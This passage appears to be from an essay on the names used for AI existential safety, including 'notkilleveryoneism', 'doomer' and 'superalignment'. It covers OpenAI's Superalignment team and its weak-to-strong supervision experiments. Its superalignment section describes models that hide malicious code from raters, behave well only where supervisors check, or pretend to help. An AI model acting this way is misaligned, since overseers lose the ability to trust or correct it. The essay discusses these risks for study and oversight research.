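Academics took up the definition along with the name. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, tell the history of "AI existential safety" and define it in the same words as Critch's follow-up post. They apply the term to people who never used it, starting with Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about machines that could design still better machines. They date the first formal work to the 2000s, when Yudkowsky and Bostrom each founded an institute. They also say that much of the field's thinking has been about alignment, the emphasis Critch had wanted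 to correct.

A commenter on the EA Forum post *Don't call it AI alignment* quoted Rob Bensinger, who had helped to spread the name "alignment" but was also willing to use "AGI existential safety" until someone found a better term. He considered it the most popular of the relatively unambiguous options.

### Shortened back to "AI safety"

One reply to Krueger's note raised what is probably the best practical objection to the name. The commenter wrote that "AI existential safety" "easily gets rounded to" plain "AI safety", which in practice often meant self-driving cars. It also overlapped with "community safety", a term for handling problems like harassment. People drop the longest and least familiar word, and here that word, "existential", is the only one that distinguishes the subject from other kinds of safety.

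AISafety.info, a website for newcomers, uses "AI safety" to mean avoiding existential risks. Its page *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control* says that the term can also include car accidents and harmful text from language models, and that people sometimes say "AI existential safety" when they mean extinction in particular. The site defines the term for its readers, so this isn't a dog whistle, but someone who sees only the site's name can't tell which meaning it uses.

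Another commenter on Krueger's note doubted that any wording could solve the problem. The commenter pointed out that researchers at the leading companies rarely worked on cars any more and now used "alignment" for making models more knowledgeable or useful. In the commenter's view, a word for catastrophic risk could not become mainstream until the idea did, and until then people would probably either water the word down or ignore it. The commenter thought even "catastrophic risk" could come to mean dozens of deaths instead of millions, and that "existential risk" was less likely to lose its meaning but still could. On this view, "AI existential safety" may have kept its meaning partly because so few people outside the field had any reason to use it.

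Krueger made a point of saying that he worked on AI existential safety, but he didn't want the term to become a label for a type of technical research, since nobody could yet say clearly which research belonged. He thought people should describe their technical work in specific terms and keep "existential safety" for the problem that motivated them and the community that shared that motivation. This use is more modest than the Future of Life Institute's, and it avoids arguments over whose project qualifies.

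The commenter who had warned about rounding had no good short alternative, but suggested that the Alignment Forum could be renamed to some pronounceable variation on "The Technical Research for AIdontkilleveryoneism Forum", since its intended subject had always been preventing extinction.

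## "AI notkilleveryoneism": the name meant to be impossible to dilute

The proposed forum name was a variation on "AI notkilleveryoneism", Eliezer Yudkowsky's word for preventing AI from killing everyone. TIME (2023) counts Yudkowsky among the founders of AI alignment and says he has spent more than two decades warning that powerful AI could, and likely will, kill all of humanity. He had once preferred "alignment" because "AI safety" sounded like an optional extra. By 2023 he was trying to replace both terms with "notkilleveryoneism", which is ugly and hard to say but also very difficult to misunderstand.

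### Soares and the treadmill

Some months earlier, Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (posted in October 2022 under the username So8res) that he usually told people he cared about "alignment" and avoided "safety". But he thought he might have to replace "alignment" soon, because it was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill". On a semantic treadmill, people adopt a new word to escape the associations of an old one, but the new word picks up the same associations and they have to replace it again.

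Soares objected to the word "safety" because he thought it named only one part of the task, not because of anything to do with chatbots. People took it to mean that a harmless but useless machine would count as success, or that nobody should ever take a risk. His own standard for calling an advanced system safe was only that deploying it carry no more than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He reasoned that the hard part was getting the odds of disaster well below certainty. Anyone who managed that with a system powerful enough to matter could probably reduce them much further, just as an engineer with a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time can usually make it more reliable. One reader replied that safety was an ongoing process, with layers of monitoring and careful deployment, and couldn't come from a single system that doesn't destroy the world.

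Soares wanted people to remember the whole project, which he saw as using AI to bring about an extremely good future. He thought they should drop any label that led them to confuse safety with that larger goal. By that standard, "notkilleveryoneism" is an odd successor to "alignment", because it covers only survival. A commenter on his post preferred two terms, "AGI safety" for making machines that don't kill everyone and "safe and beneficial AGI" for the larger project. The commenter also thought "AGI" would resist dilution better than "AI" because it implies a certain level of power, but acknowledged that this would stop working if "AGI" became diluted too.

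### The coinage and the reason for it

The dictionary entry *AI notkilleveryoneism* on legost.in, which uses data from the volunteer-edited Wiktionary, credits Yudkowsky with coining the word in 2023 but doesn't give the occasion. If the year is right, he must have coined it in the first ten weeks, because by early March Zvi Mowshowitz was using it as a heading in *AI #3*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, apparently expecting readers to recognise it. On 21 March, a post on MIRI's website introduced its subject as a class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". The older word in brackets suggests that the writer wasn't sure everyone would know the new one.

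Yudkowsky had been using the phrase from which the word was built for longer than that. Soares's 2022 post quotes him as saying that practically all the difficulty lay in getting to "less than certainty of killing literally everyone", and that if there were any survivors, you had solved alignment. In the spring of 2023, Yudkowsky responded in a magazine essay to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development. He thought solving safety for superhuman intelligence could easily take thirty years, and by safety he meant "not killing literally everyone". The new noun put into one word a qualification that he otherwise had to add whenever he said "safety".

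The most direct evidence of why Yudkowsky wanted a new term is second-hand, from a 2023 forum argument about what to call people who fear extinction from AI. A critic of the movement remarked that "AI safety" supposedly now referred to a different group with a different political programme. Someone asked who these people were, and the reply quoted Yudkowsky as saying that the term now covered "short-term publishable, fundable, 'relatable' topics affiliated with academic-left handwringing". One participant assumed that he meant "Timnit Gebru and friends", referring to the computer scientist known for her research on bias in AI systems. Another objected that, if so, Yudkowsky was wrong, because people usually call that kind of work AI ethics.

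In this remark, Yudkowsky is talking about which researchers had taken over the name and what they studied. He doesn't mention refusals, content policies or censorship. His complaint has some overlap with complaints about censorship, because concern about racial and gender bias also gave companies a reason to filter what their products said, and his scorn for the "academic left" resembles that of people who call chatbots woke. But his objection to topics that are easy to publish and fund would apply even if no company had trained a model to refuse anything. On this evidence, he coined the word to separate himself from other researchers, and any benefit to people annoyed by chatbots was incidental.

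Relations between the two groups of researchers were already bad. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) recalls a talk that Scott Aaronson, a leading quantum computing expert, gave in November 2022, early in a year's leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Aaronson admitted that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Yitz had offered little evidence that outsiders mixed up different kinds of safety work. Aaronson, just the sort of person the field wanted to recruit, is at least one example, although his confusion was about fields of research, not chatbot rules.

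### A word no company would want

By Critch's and Krueger's accounts, people who feared extinction had adopted "AI safety" because it was respectable and broad, but those qualities also attracted everyone else to the term. Yudkowsky's word is neither respectable nor broad. A company can say that it has improved the safety of its image generator by blocking gore, but it would look ridiculous if it announced progress in notkilleveryoneism, and customers might worry that the previous version had been dangerous.

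The critic in the forum argument said that "entryism", the tactic of joining a group in order to take it over, had led Yudkowsky to abandon "AI safety". The quotation about "academic-left handwringing" doesn't explain why he chose such an awkward replacement, but a name with no prestige is a fairly good defence against entryism, since there is little to gain by taking it. The name also keeps out some people the movement would like to have, such as young researchers who want university posts and have much the same reasons to avoid the word as companies do.

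The ending "-ism" is a stranger choice, because people tend to use it for creeds and political movements and rarely for fields of research. In one later forum exchange, a commenter used the word as the name of a side. The commenter argued from surveys that most people already had serious concerns about AI and were therefore in some sense "onboard with 'AI Notkilleveryoneism'". The commenter thought the real problem was making the public aware of how many people were already on that "team".

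"AI notkilleveryoneism" is of limited use as a label because even people who think the danger is absurd are against killing everyone. People disagree about whether AI might do it and what they should give up to prevent it, and the name doesn't settle either question. "AI safety" has the same weakness, but "notkilleveryoneism" also makes the other side sound as if it favours extinction. That implication may satisfy people who think the AI companies are being reckless, but it's unlikely to persuade anyone who works at one.

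Even this word can be diluted. The entry on legost.in defines it as "AI safety" and adds in brackets that this means preventing harms "such as literal human extinction". Because of the "such as", the definition also covers smaller harms, and a reader who relied on it would think Yudkowsky had invented a synonym for the term he was trying to get rid of.

### How people used it

Mowshowitz's newsletter had a regular section called "Bad AI NotKillEveryoneism Takes", where he answered arguments about extinction that he thought were poor, including some from the investor Marc Andreessen, who later commented on the word. By the third issue, Mowshowitz hoped he had dealt with "most of the classic vintages", and he planned to turn them into a numbered list that people could refer to. The first part of the newsletter covered current AI developments, and a later part covered what he described as "not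 destroying all value in the universe".

In the first part of the same issue, Mowshowitz discussed what might make one company's model worth more than another's, and suggested removing the safeguards. If he were writing a program that used a language model, he wouldn't want the model to refuse his questions as inappropriate, almost regardless of the reason. He didn't seem to see any tension between this and his fear of extinction, and there isn't an obvious one. A regular reader could see that his complaint about refusals was separate from his worry about extinction. This is close to what Yitz had asked for six months earlier, though Mowshowitz doesn't present "notkilleveryoneism" as an answer to the problem of refusals, and his readers were hardly the politicians and business leaders Yitz was worried about.

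The word was still in use two years later. A LessWrong commenter called for "AI Notkilleveryoneism research" in the discussion of *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, Ben Landau-Taylor's January 2025 essay on the movement's failures. Others in that discussion still said "alignment". One of them wrote that people who think about the subject don't know how far the techniques for aligning language models will carry over to much more powerful systems. The comment used "aligning" for both training today's chatbots and preventing a catastrophe, but the other participants already knew the difference, so they were unlikely to misunderstand it and had little need for a special word.

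### Whether the joke is a handicap

The most obvious complaint about "notkilleveryoneism" is that it sounds unserious. A post on the EA Forum, *Anti foom stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing*, made a similar complaint about "FOOM", the field's comic-book word for an AI suddenly improving itself far beyond human abilities. A commenter disagreed with one of the post's examples, "woke". The commenter argued that activists had used that word very successfully to point out a threat and gather an international coalition against it, and that "the fact that the name is a bit silly" hadn't stopped them.

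The activists in this example opposed wokeness, so it mainly shows that a silly name can be very useful to people attacking what it refers to. "Doomer" has a similar history, and Yudkowsky could not have wanted that for his own word.

There is a better defence in another forum discussion about how to explain this work to outsiders. A commenter there thought that people with a far-fetched-sounding idea can either choose language that makes it sound ordinary, or accept that it sounds crazy and talk in a way that shows they know it. "AI safety" was the first option, and "notkilleveryoneism" is a very clear case of the second, since a listener can tell that the speaker knows how it sounds and is saying it anyway.

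But this works best while the idea still sounds crazy, and the word appeared just as that was changing. In *AI Notkilleveryoneism*, a very short blog post from May, Worley (2023) was pleased that people could suddenly talk more openly after the pause letter and Yudkowsky's reply to it. Worley hoped it might even have become acceptable to say how hard the problem was, and to say that people might have to manage it through social coordination for a long time before finding a technical solution. The Statement on AI Risk, which Krueger had initiated, came out later that month. It used the ordinary word "extinction", and the heads of several leading AI companies signed it.

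Those signatures suggest that stating the outcome, as Yudkowsky's word does, isn't enough to keep companies away. Their leaders evidently didn't mind a public statement about extinction when the language was dignified. "Notkilleveryoneism" is probably protected mostly by being embarrassing, which also makes it hard for a minister or a professor to use. "Extinction risk" is just as clear to a stranger and doesn't require explaining a joke.

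### Whether everyone would die

Some people who are very worried about AI don't think it would kill everyone. In a LessWrong essay responding to the blogger nostalgebraist, one writer said that "we doomers" are unhappy about AI killing all humans because they are human and don't want AIs to murder them. A commenter objected to the phrase "all humans". The commenter thought that if misaligned AIs took over, the chance that literally everyone would die was probably below 50%, but that there was a substantial chance at least a billion people would.

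The commenter gave two reasons for expecting survivors. An AI might be at least a tiny bit kind, just as humans probably wouldn't kill every member of an alien species. It might also benefit from keeping people alive, if it could trade on having done so. Yudkowsky had acknowledged a bizarre version of this second possibility, in which an AI stores people and sells them to aliens a billion years later. Soares had said he was "somewhat persuaded" that leaving such outcomes out altogether could mislead people. The commenter therefore suspected both men of being somewhat disingenuous when they talked about everyone dying, or at least of having pushed the claim hard before thinking much about exactly what would happen.

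The commenter illustrated the problem with the name by imagining someone who works on "Putin not-kill-everybody-in-US-ism". This person doesn't expect Vladimir Putin to kill everybody in the United States. They mostly want to stop him from gaining more power, because that could lead to a war that kills more than ten million people. The work is sensible, but the name is misleading about what the person expects to happen.

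The essayist replied that a person can say they work on the notkilleveryoneism problem, and that an AI takeover is extremely likely, without claiming that the death of every human is extremely likely. The essayist accepted that it would be a mistake to confuse the aim with the forecast, and changed the sentence to say that doomers were unhappy about "the possibility of" AI killing all humans. The commenter still thought the name was misleading by default when used by someone who didn't consider killing everyone a central outcome.

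The essayist is right that a name for an aim doesn't have to be a prediction. Airlines work to prevent crashes they think are very unlikely. The Putin example is harder to answer, because it concerns someone who has named their work after a disaster other than the one they mainly expect. "Notkilleveryoneism" is accurate enough for Yudkowsky, who does expect nearly everybody to die, but the commenter would be saying something slightly false every time they used it. A vague name like "AI safety" can't be wrong in this way, because it doesn't specify an outcome.

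How much this matters depends on what a person cares about. People concerned mostly with the very long-term future may think losing it to machines is about equally terrible whether or not a few humans survive. The commenter pointed out that Soares and Yudkowsky therefore had little reason to examine the question closely, though it could be decisive for someone else. Some people think humans would probably survive in good conditions even if AIs ended up in control. If they hear that the problem is everyone dying, they may reasonably conclude that they have no reason to object to what the AI companies are doing.

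"AI existential safety" covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, since that counts as an existential catastrophe. Taken literally, "notkilleveryoneism" excludes that future, along with anything worse than death. Worley thought it still felt "weird" to talk about the stakes being higher than merely killing all humans, and a name that mentions only killing everyone won't make that easier. Critch and Krueger had accepted a similar limit in ARCHES. Yudkowsky's word gains clarity in the same way, but its meaning is harder to broaden later because the limit is in the name.

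### "Doomer" and the missing name

The essayist in that exchange mentioned that they didn't use the term "notkilleveryoneism", though they sometimes said "extinction risk". They had also written "we doomers", so at least one person on Yudkowsky's side of the argument had adopted the critics' word but not his.

"Doomer" is a name, used mostly by critics, for people who expect AI to cause extinction. *Some reasons to not say doomer* started the 2023 argument in which Yudkowsky's remark about "relatable" topics came up. The post mainly argued that the label turns the belief that AI will probably go badly, which a person can revise when the evidence changes, into an identity, with a tribe to belong to and an opposing tribe to argue with. It added that the word sounds like "boomer", which younger people use to dismiss older ones, and that outsiders use it more often than the people it describes.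 It suggested "AI pessimist" for those who think a bad outcome quite likely and "AI concerned" for those who think the outcome could be bad enough to worry about.

The critic's reply best explains the practical problem with Yudkowsky's word. The critic wrote that the movement used to call itself the AI safety or AI alignment community, until Yudkowsky "led a campaign to strike those terms" in favour of one that was unsuitable and that hardly anyone had adopted. Even the post asking people not to say "doomer" didn't mention it. But the movement was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a significant political programme, so other people were bound to talk about it and needed something to call it. When the critic had to choose between "AI safety", which people called inaccurate, and "doomer", which they called rude, the critic preferred to be rude, but promised to switch if the movement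 would agree on a name and use it.

This is somewhat unfair, because a movement with no central authority can't easily agree on a name, and a writer can always describe what people believe. *Some reasons to not say doomer* recommends such descriptions, like "people who think AI is worth worrying about", and argues that their length is an advantage because it makes people talk about ideas instead of groups. But speakers who mention a group often won't keep repeating a phrase that long, and headline writers won't use it. The critic was right that someone else would supply a short name if the movement didn't. The critic found "AI pessimist" tolerable but expected that if it caught on, it would suffer the same entryism as "AI safety". Another participant thought the only hope was for somebody to start using a catchy name without asking and see whether it spread, which Yudkowsky had just tried.

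"Doomer" wasn't a precise alternative. The post's writer had taken it to mean someone who puts the chance of doom above about 80%, then asked a few people at a party and found that they understood it differently. A separate guide to the term distinguishes people who think extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifices from people who think it highly probable. Yudkowsky belongs to the second group. The first includes many AI researchers and the heads of some AI companies, who would be surprised to be called doomers. The word was as loose as "AI safety", but it was short and everybody knew roughly whom critics meant by it.

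By January 2025, the word "doomers" had appeared in the title of a Palladium Magazine essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. In it, Landau-Taylor (2025) described a growing coalition that opposed AI development for fear that smarter-than-human machines would destroy humanity. He traced its influence to debates among academics and people on the internet, especially in the rationalist and effective altruist movements, the communities around LessWrong and the EA Forum. He argued that these activists had so far only sped up AI development and were on course to do so again. His criticism did not concern what they call themselves, but the title introduced them to readers by a name their critics preferred.

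People in the field were still looking for a name of their own. A forum commenter suggested that there should perhaps be a standard name for all work to reduce existential risk from AI, including lobbying, government policy and model testing, so that "AI alignment" could regain a narrower meaning. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* (2026), Krueger described himself as a long-time member of "(what's currently called)" the AI (existential) safety community.

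## "Superalignment": a company's name for aligning systems smarter than people

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI introduced its own name for a worry closely related to the one behind "notkilleveryoneism". *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI thought that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might arrive within the decade and could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". The team was to work out how people could make AI systems much smarter than themselves follow human intent. OpenAI called this problem "superintelligence alignment" and the team "Superalignment". By December, its researchers were also calling the problem "superalignment".

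OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical challenges and promised to devote "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" to them over that time. Leike explained that the amount "secured to date" covered everything OpenAI could already use or had ordered. It didn't cover later purchases, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of the total if OpenAI kept growing. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for the 80,000 Hours podcast, raised this objection on behalf of a sceptical listener. Leike replied that the right comparison was with OpenAI's previous investment in alignment, and that the increase was a lot more than threefold.

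A year later, a TIME profile of Leike omitted this qualification and described the promise as 20% of OpenAI's "total computing resources", which is more than the company had offered.

Leike described the mid-2027 deadline as a compromise. Nobody knew how much time there would be, and he wanted an ambitious target that the team might still meet. If the team missed it, he said, OpenAI would have to tell the public.

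### Why human supervision would fail

Training on human feedback depends on people being able to tell which of two answers is better. Leike thought this mostly worked in 2023 because ChatGPT's tasks weren't very complicated. GPT-4 could help someone write a piece of code, but it wasn't smart enough to hide something malicious in it from a programmer. A later model might write a whole codebase and be able to hide something malicious there. A rater who missed the problem would reward the model for it.

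Even an honest and careful rater could teach a model the wrong lesson. Leike pointed out that this kind of training teaches a model to avoid the mistakes people would find, and that the model might generalise to avoiding all mistakes or learn to avoid only the ones people notice. He described his team's job as telling apart a system that truly wants to help and one that only pretends to, even though both look exactly the same when people are looking. Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* uses "superalignment" in roughly this sense, and adds that AI systems may build their successors in ways that require completely different techniques.

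OpenAI planned to get around the limits of human supervision by building an "automated alignment researcher" about as capable as a human one. The company would run it on a huge amount of computing power and have it help align more capable systems. To prepare for this, the team would use AI to help people check the work of other AI, an approach known as scalable oversight. Leike reasoned that it is much easier for a programmer to confirm a bug that an assistant has pointed out than to find every bug alone. The team would also search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them.

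In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan argued that a machine able to do original alignment research would have to be creative, good at planning and very knowledgeable about how AI systems go wrong. That combination sounded dangerous to him, so anyone who could make such a machine trustworthy might already have solved most of the problem. Leike thought only experience could settle which abilities would arrive first. He also argued that the machine wouldn't need long-term goals, because people could give it small, well-defined tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment. Filan doubted that anyone could choose the next experiment well without keeping the larger goal in mind. Leike answered that people could put that goal in the instructions and judge each suggestion as it came, without waiting years to see how the project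 turned out.

The same machine could also be used to make AI more powerful. Leike accepted this but thought alignment would gain more, because far fewer people worked on it and each would get proportionally more help. That is plausible if alignment researchers get the same access as the people making AI more powerful, but a company that also sells AI would decide who gets access.

The name "superalignment" slightly overstated the work, because it described where OpenAI hoped the programme would end up. OpenAI said in a footnote that it chose "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability. But the first system the team hoped to align would be only about as smart as the best human researchers, and Leike told Wiblin not to picture anything vastly smarter than people.

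### What happened to the work on ChatGPT

OpenAI said the new team's work was "in addition to" its work on "improving the safety of current models like ChatGPT". It also listed misuse, disinformation, bias, economic disruption and overreliance on AI as separate concerns. The company thus kept "safety" for its products and used a new word, "superalignment", for the problem that could end in extinction.

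Leike told Filan that OpenAI's alignment team had two halves before the name "superalignment" was in use. The "practical alignment" half worked on the company's most capable models, in particular GPT-4. The "scalable alignment" half worked on problems that didn't exist yet. When ChatGPT became a big product, the practical work spread to many other teams and grew to involve more than a hundred people, possibly several hundred. The scalable half became the Superalignment team, which had about 20 people.

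Leike explained the name by saying "we wanted to really emphasize that we are trying to align superintelligence", and he denied that it was a way of saying the other work didn't matter. Neither he nor OpenAI's announcement mentioned censorship or refusals. Leike also didn't cite being tired of explaining which kind of alignment the company did, though people there may have been. OpenAI's definition of the problem left content policy out of "superalignment", but nobody at OpenAI presented this as an answer to people who disliked the policy.

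Sutskever also separated concerns about today's products from his own. In an interview released that July, which a LessWrong user transcribed as *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, he called it "very valid" to worry about the tools people already had, "but that's not where I allocate my concern". He worried about what AI might be able to do in a decade or so. Alignment was only the first of three challenges he named. The second was that people with their own interests would control superintelligent machines, and the third was that even a good arrangement might not survive natural selection among ideas and organisations. Critch and Krueger had also thought alignment alone wouldn't be enough.

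When Filan asked how the team related to efforts such as reducing the slurs ChatGPT produced, Leike said that being close to the product teams was part of the reason for working at OpenAI. He added that if his team's methods were any good, they should help align GPT-5, and that this would show whether the research was on track.

The boundary was also blurry for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Leike told Wiblin that fixing jailbreaks and monitoring for abuse belonged with the ChatGPT product, while his team took on "alignment problems that we don't really have yet". But he had just included resistance to jailbreaks among the research problems that smarter systems would raise. He later moved to Anthropic, and his homepage, as copied by Longterm Wiki, lists robustness to jailbreaks among his team's subjects there, alongside the kind of research he had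 led at OpenAI.

This overlap is hard to avoid because OpenAI distinguishes superalignment from other alignment work by how capable the system is, without specifying what the system should or shouldn't do. Like Christiano's definition of alignment, OpenAI's definition leaves open whose intent counts, so a superintelligent assistant that enforced its maker's content policy would meet it. Anyone who considers refusals censorship could accept that superalignment has nothing to do with today's ChatGPT and still wonder what the finished product would refuse to do.

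### Training a strong model with a weak one

Nobody had a superhuman model to practise on, so the team's best-known experiment used substitutes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a small language model stood in for the human supervisor and a much larger one for the superhuman system. The experiment tested whether the large model would perform only as well as its teacher.

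For each task, they first trained the small model on correct answers and measured how well it did on questions it hadn't seen. They then had the small model label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, including the mistakes. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do when the labels had no mistakes. They called this score the ceiling.

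They summarised the outcome as the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (large model's score with the weak teacher − weak teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of the questions right and the large one gets 90% with a perfect teacher. If the large model gets 75% after learning from the small one, it has recovered half the gap, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

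There was some reason to expect a good result. The large model had already been trained on an enormous amount of text and could presumably tell, for example, whether a sentence expresses a positive opinion. The small model only needed to indicate which of the large model's existing abilities to use. But the training rewarded the large model for copying the small one, including its errors.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. On 22 standard language tasks, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when learning from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, the PGR could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest teachers.

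The third task was predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, which is the reward model's job in training on human feedback. Here the large models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is the most worrying result for OpenAI's purposes, because companies use training on human feedback to align their chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that such training would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

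They then tried to improve the results, but no method worked on every task. On the language tasks, they changed the training to also reward the large model for being confident in its own answers, even where these contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For chess, they had each model teach a slightly larger one, which helped most with the largest students. This stepwise method did little for the language tasks and nothing for the reward models.

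They also looked at why the large models outdid their teachers. When a student was much larger than its teacher, it often improved at first and then got worse as it learned to reproduce the teacher's errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on the language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct answers, which a real supervisor of a superhuman system wouldn't have. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did, although the training rewarded both for copying.

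Burns and colleagues named two ways their experiment might be too easy. A superhuman model will probably know a great deal about how people think, so it may imitate a human supervisor's mistakes much more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's. Their large models had also learned from text written by people, who can do all these tasks well. Nobody has written down examples of superhuman work for a future model to learn from. The high PGRs are therefore encouraging about language models but weak evidence about superintelligence.

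*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyzes some of this mathematically. For tasks that sort things into categories, it gives upper and lower bounds on the strong model's errors, and traces the main limitations to the weak teacher and the training objective. The teacher has to be fairly accurate and well calibrated, so that when it is 80% sure of something, it is right about 80% of the time. The strong model shouldn't train for too long on the teacher's labels, which fits the decline Burns and colleagues saw. For tasks that predict a quantity, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the strong model beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Experiments with language models and simpler networks supported the theory.

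The original plan may not meet the condition on the teacher. People would be supervising work they didn't fully understand, so they might be neither accurate nor good at judging how sure they should be.

A worse possibility is that the strong model behaves well only where its teacher can check. Leike had already described this danger when he compared a system that truly wants to help with one that is pretending. The bibliography *‘AI safety’ tag* lists a 2024 paper on it by Yang and colleagues, *Super(ficial)-Alignment: Strong Models May Deceive Weak Models in Weak-To-Strong Generalization*. The title puns on the team's name, which was familiar by then.

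### The end of the team

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, and the company then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs. In a series of posts explaining his resignation, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for computing power.

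A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported in Fortune that the company had never kept that promise. Six people familiar with the team's work said its allocation never came close to 20%. They also said that senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra computing power between quarterly budgets. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

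OpenAI never explained how to measure its promise, so it is difficult to say exactly when the company broke it. One source said the team didn't know whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth. Leike had told Wiblin that the computing power was for solving the problem and not necessarily for his team, since another group might be better at running the team's methods on a large scale. OpenAI might in theory have kept its word by using a lot of computing power later or through other teams. But if it intended to do so, it had little reason to keep refusing requests from the team it had called its "chief basic research bet".

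The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the shortage had been there from the beginning. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had taught Sutskever, said in remarks that Fortune (2024) repeated that people like Sutskever wanted significant resources for safety, while people interested in profits, like Altman, didn't.

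Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was building than on working out how to make far more powerful ones safe. There is a case for that approach, since Leike had also wanted feedback from real products. But it put the problem of making future models safe back among the company's ordinary safety work, where it had been hard to see before OpenAI named it.

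### How other people used the word

The word stayed in use after OpenAI disbanded the team. Jonker and McGrath's *What is superalignment?*, an IBM explainer, defines superalignment as "the process of supervising, controlling and governing artificial superintelligence systems". It contrasts this with present-day alignment, which largely tries to make models helpful, safe and reliable, for instance by keeping chatbots from perpetuating human bias. Even a reader who knew nothing about OpenAI would learn from this that the word refers to future systems rather than to how ChatGPT behaves.

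However, the definition had broadened a little within two years of OpenAI's announcement. *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (2025), an academic position paper, credits OpenAI with proposing the "Superalignment Problem" and defines it in almost the same words as IBM, adding that the systems should "remain aligned with human values and goals". OpenAI's announcement contains no such sentence. The company had asked how to make these systems follow human *intent*, which is closer to Christiano's narrow sense of "alignment". "Governing" a superintelligence could also include laws and institutions, which OpenAI had listed as a separate need.

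This drift is much milder than what happened to "alignment", because every version still concerns machines smarter than people. The prefix is the main reason. A company can describe a politer chatbot as better aligned, but calling it superaligned would imply that the company had built a superintelligence.

In a short post titled *AI Safety*, one blogger disliked the term "AI safety" because it covered everything from biased models to the destruction of humanity. The blogger used "Super-aligning" for preventing that destruction, but didn't propose it as a replacement and had no better terms to suggest. The blogger understood what superalignment was for, but still doubted that it would work and distrusted the "tech lords" who would decide what a good superintelligence should want. A single post is little evidence of how common this view was.

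### "Safe like nuclear safety"

In June 2024, about a month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever announced a company called Safe Superintelligence. According to its founding statement, the company has "one goal and one product", and its name is also its mission and entire product roadmap. It intends to make AI more capable as fast as possible while keeping its safety work ahead.

"Safe" could mean so many things that Sutskever had to explain it at once, telling Bloomberg that he meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'". TIME and AIwire (2024) both quoted the remark, and GZERO Media noted that "trust and safety" refers to content moderation. None of the people behind the earlier names had distinguished catastrophe from content rules so directly and briefly.

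Sutskever's contrast also looked like a comment on OpenAI, his old employer. TIME pointed out that one of the company's core safety principles was to "be a pioneer in trust and safety". Renbarger wrote in the technology newsletter *A Superintelligent Startup...Perplexity's Tricky Web Crawlers* (2024) that Sutskever had made the remark "rather pointedly".

He was already using the comparison before the quarrel at OpenAI. In the July 2023 interview, he compared superintelligence to a nuclear reactor. He said people want the energy, but they have to be sure the reactor won't melt down, even if there is an earthquake or someone smashes a truck into it. The comparison explains why he put content moderation in a different category, since engineers who keep a reactor from melting down don't concern themselves with what people watch on the televisions it powers.

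Sutskever didn't say that moderation was censorship or that companies should do less of it. People who wanted stricter rules for chatbots and people who wanted none could both accept his distinction. As with "superalignment", his stated concern was the scale of the danger. In the launch interview excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Launches Venture For Safe Superintelligence*, he said that at the most basic level a safe superintelligence "will not harm humanity at a large scale".

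He then said he would also like it to be "a force for good" and to operate on some key values. His first requirement has little to do with content policy, but this second one raises the question of whose values the machine should follow, which people also argue about when a chatbot refuses a request. A company that means to build a superintelligence with good values can't leave that argument entirely to its trust and safety department.

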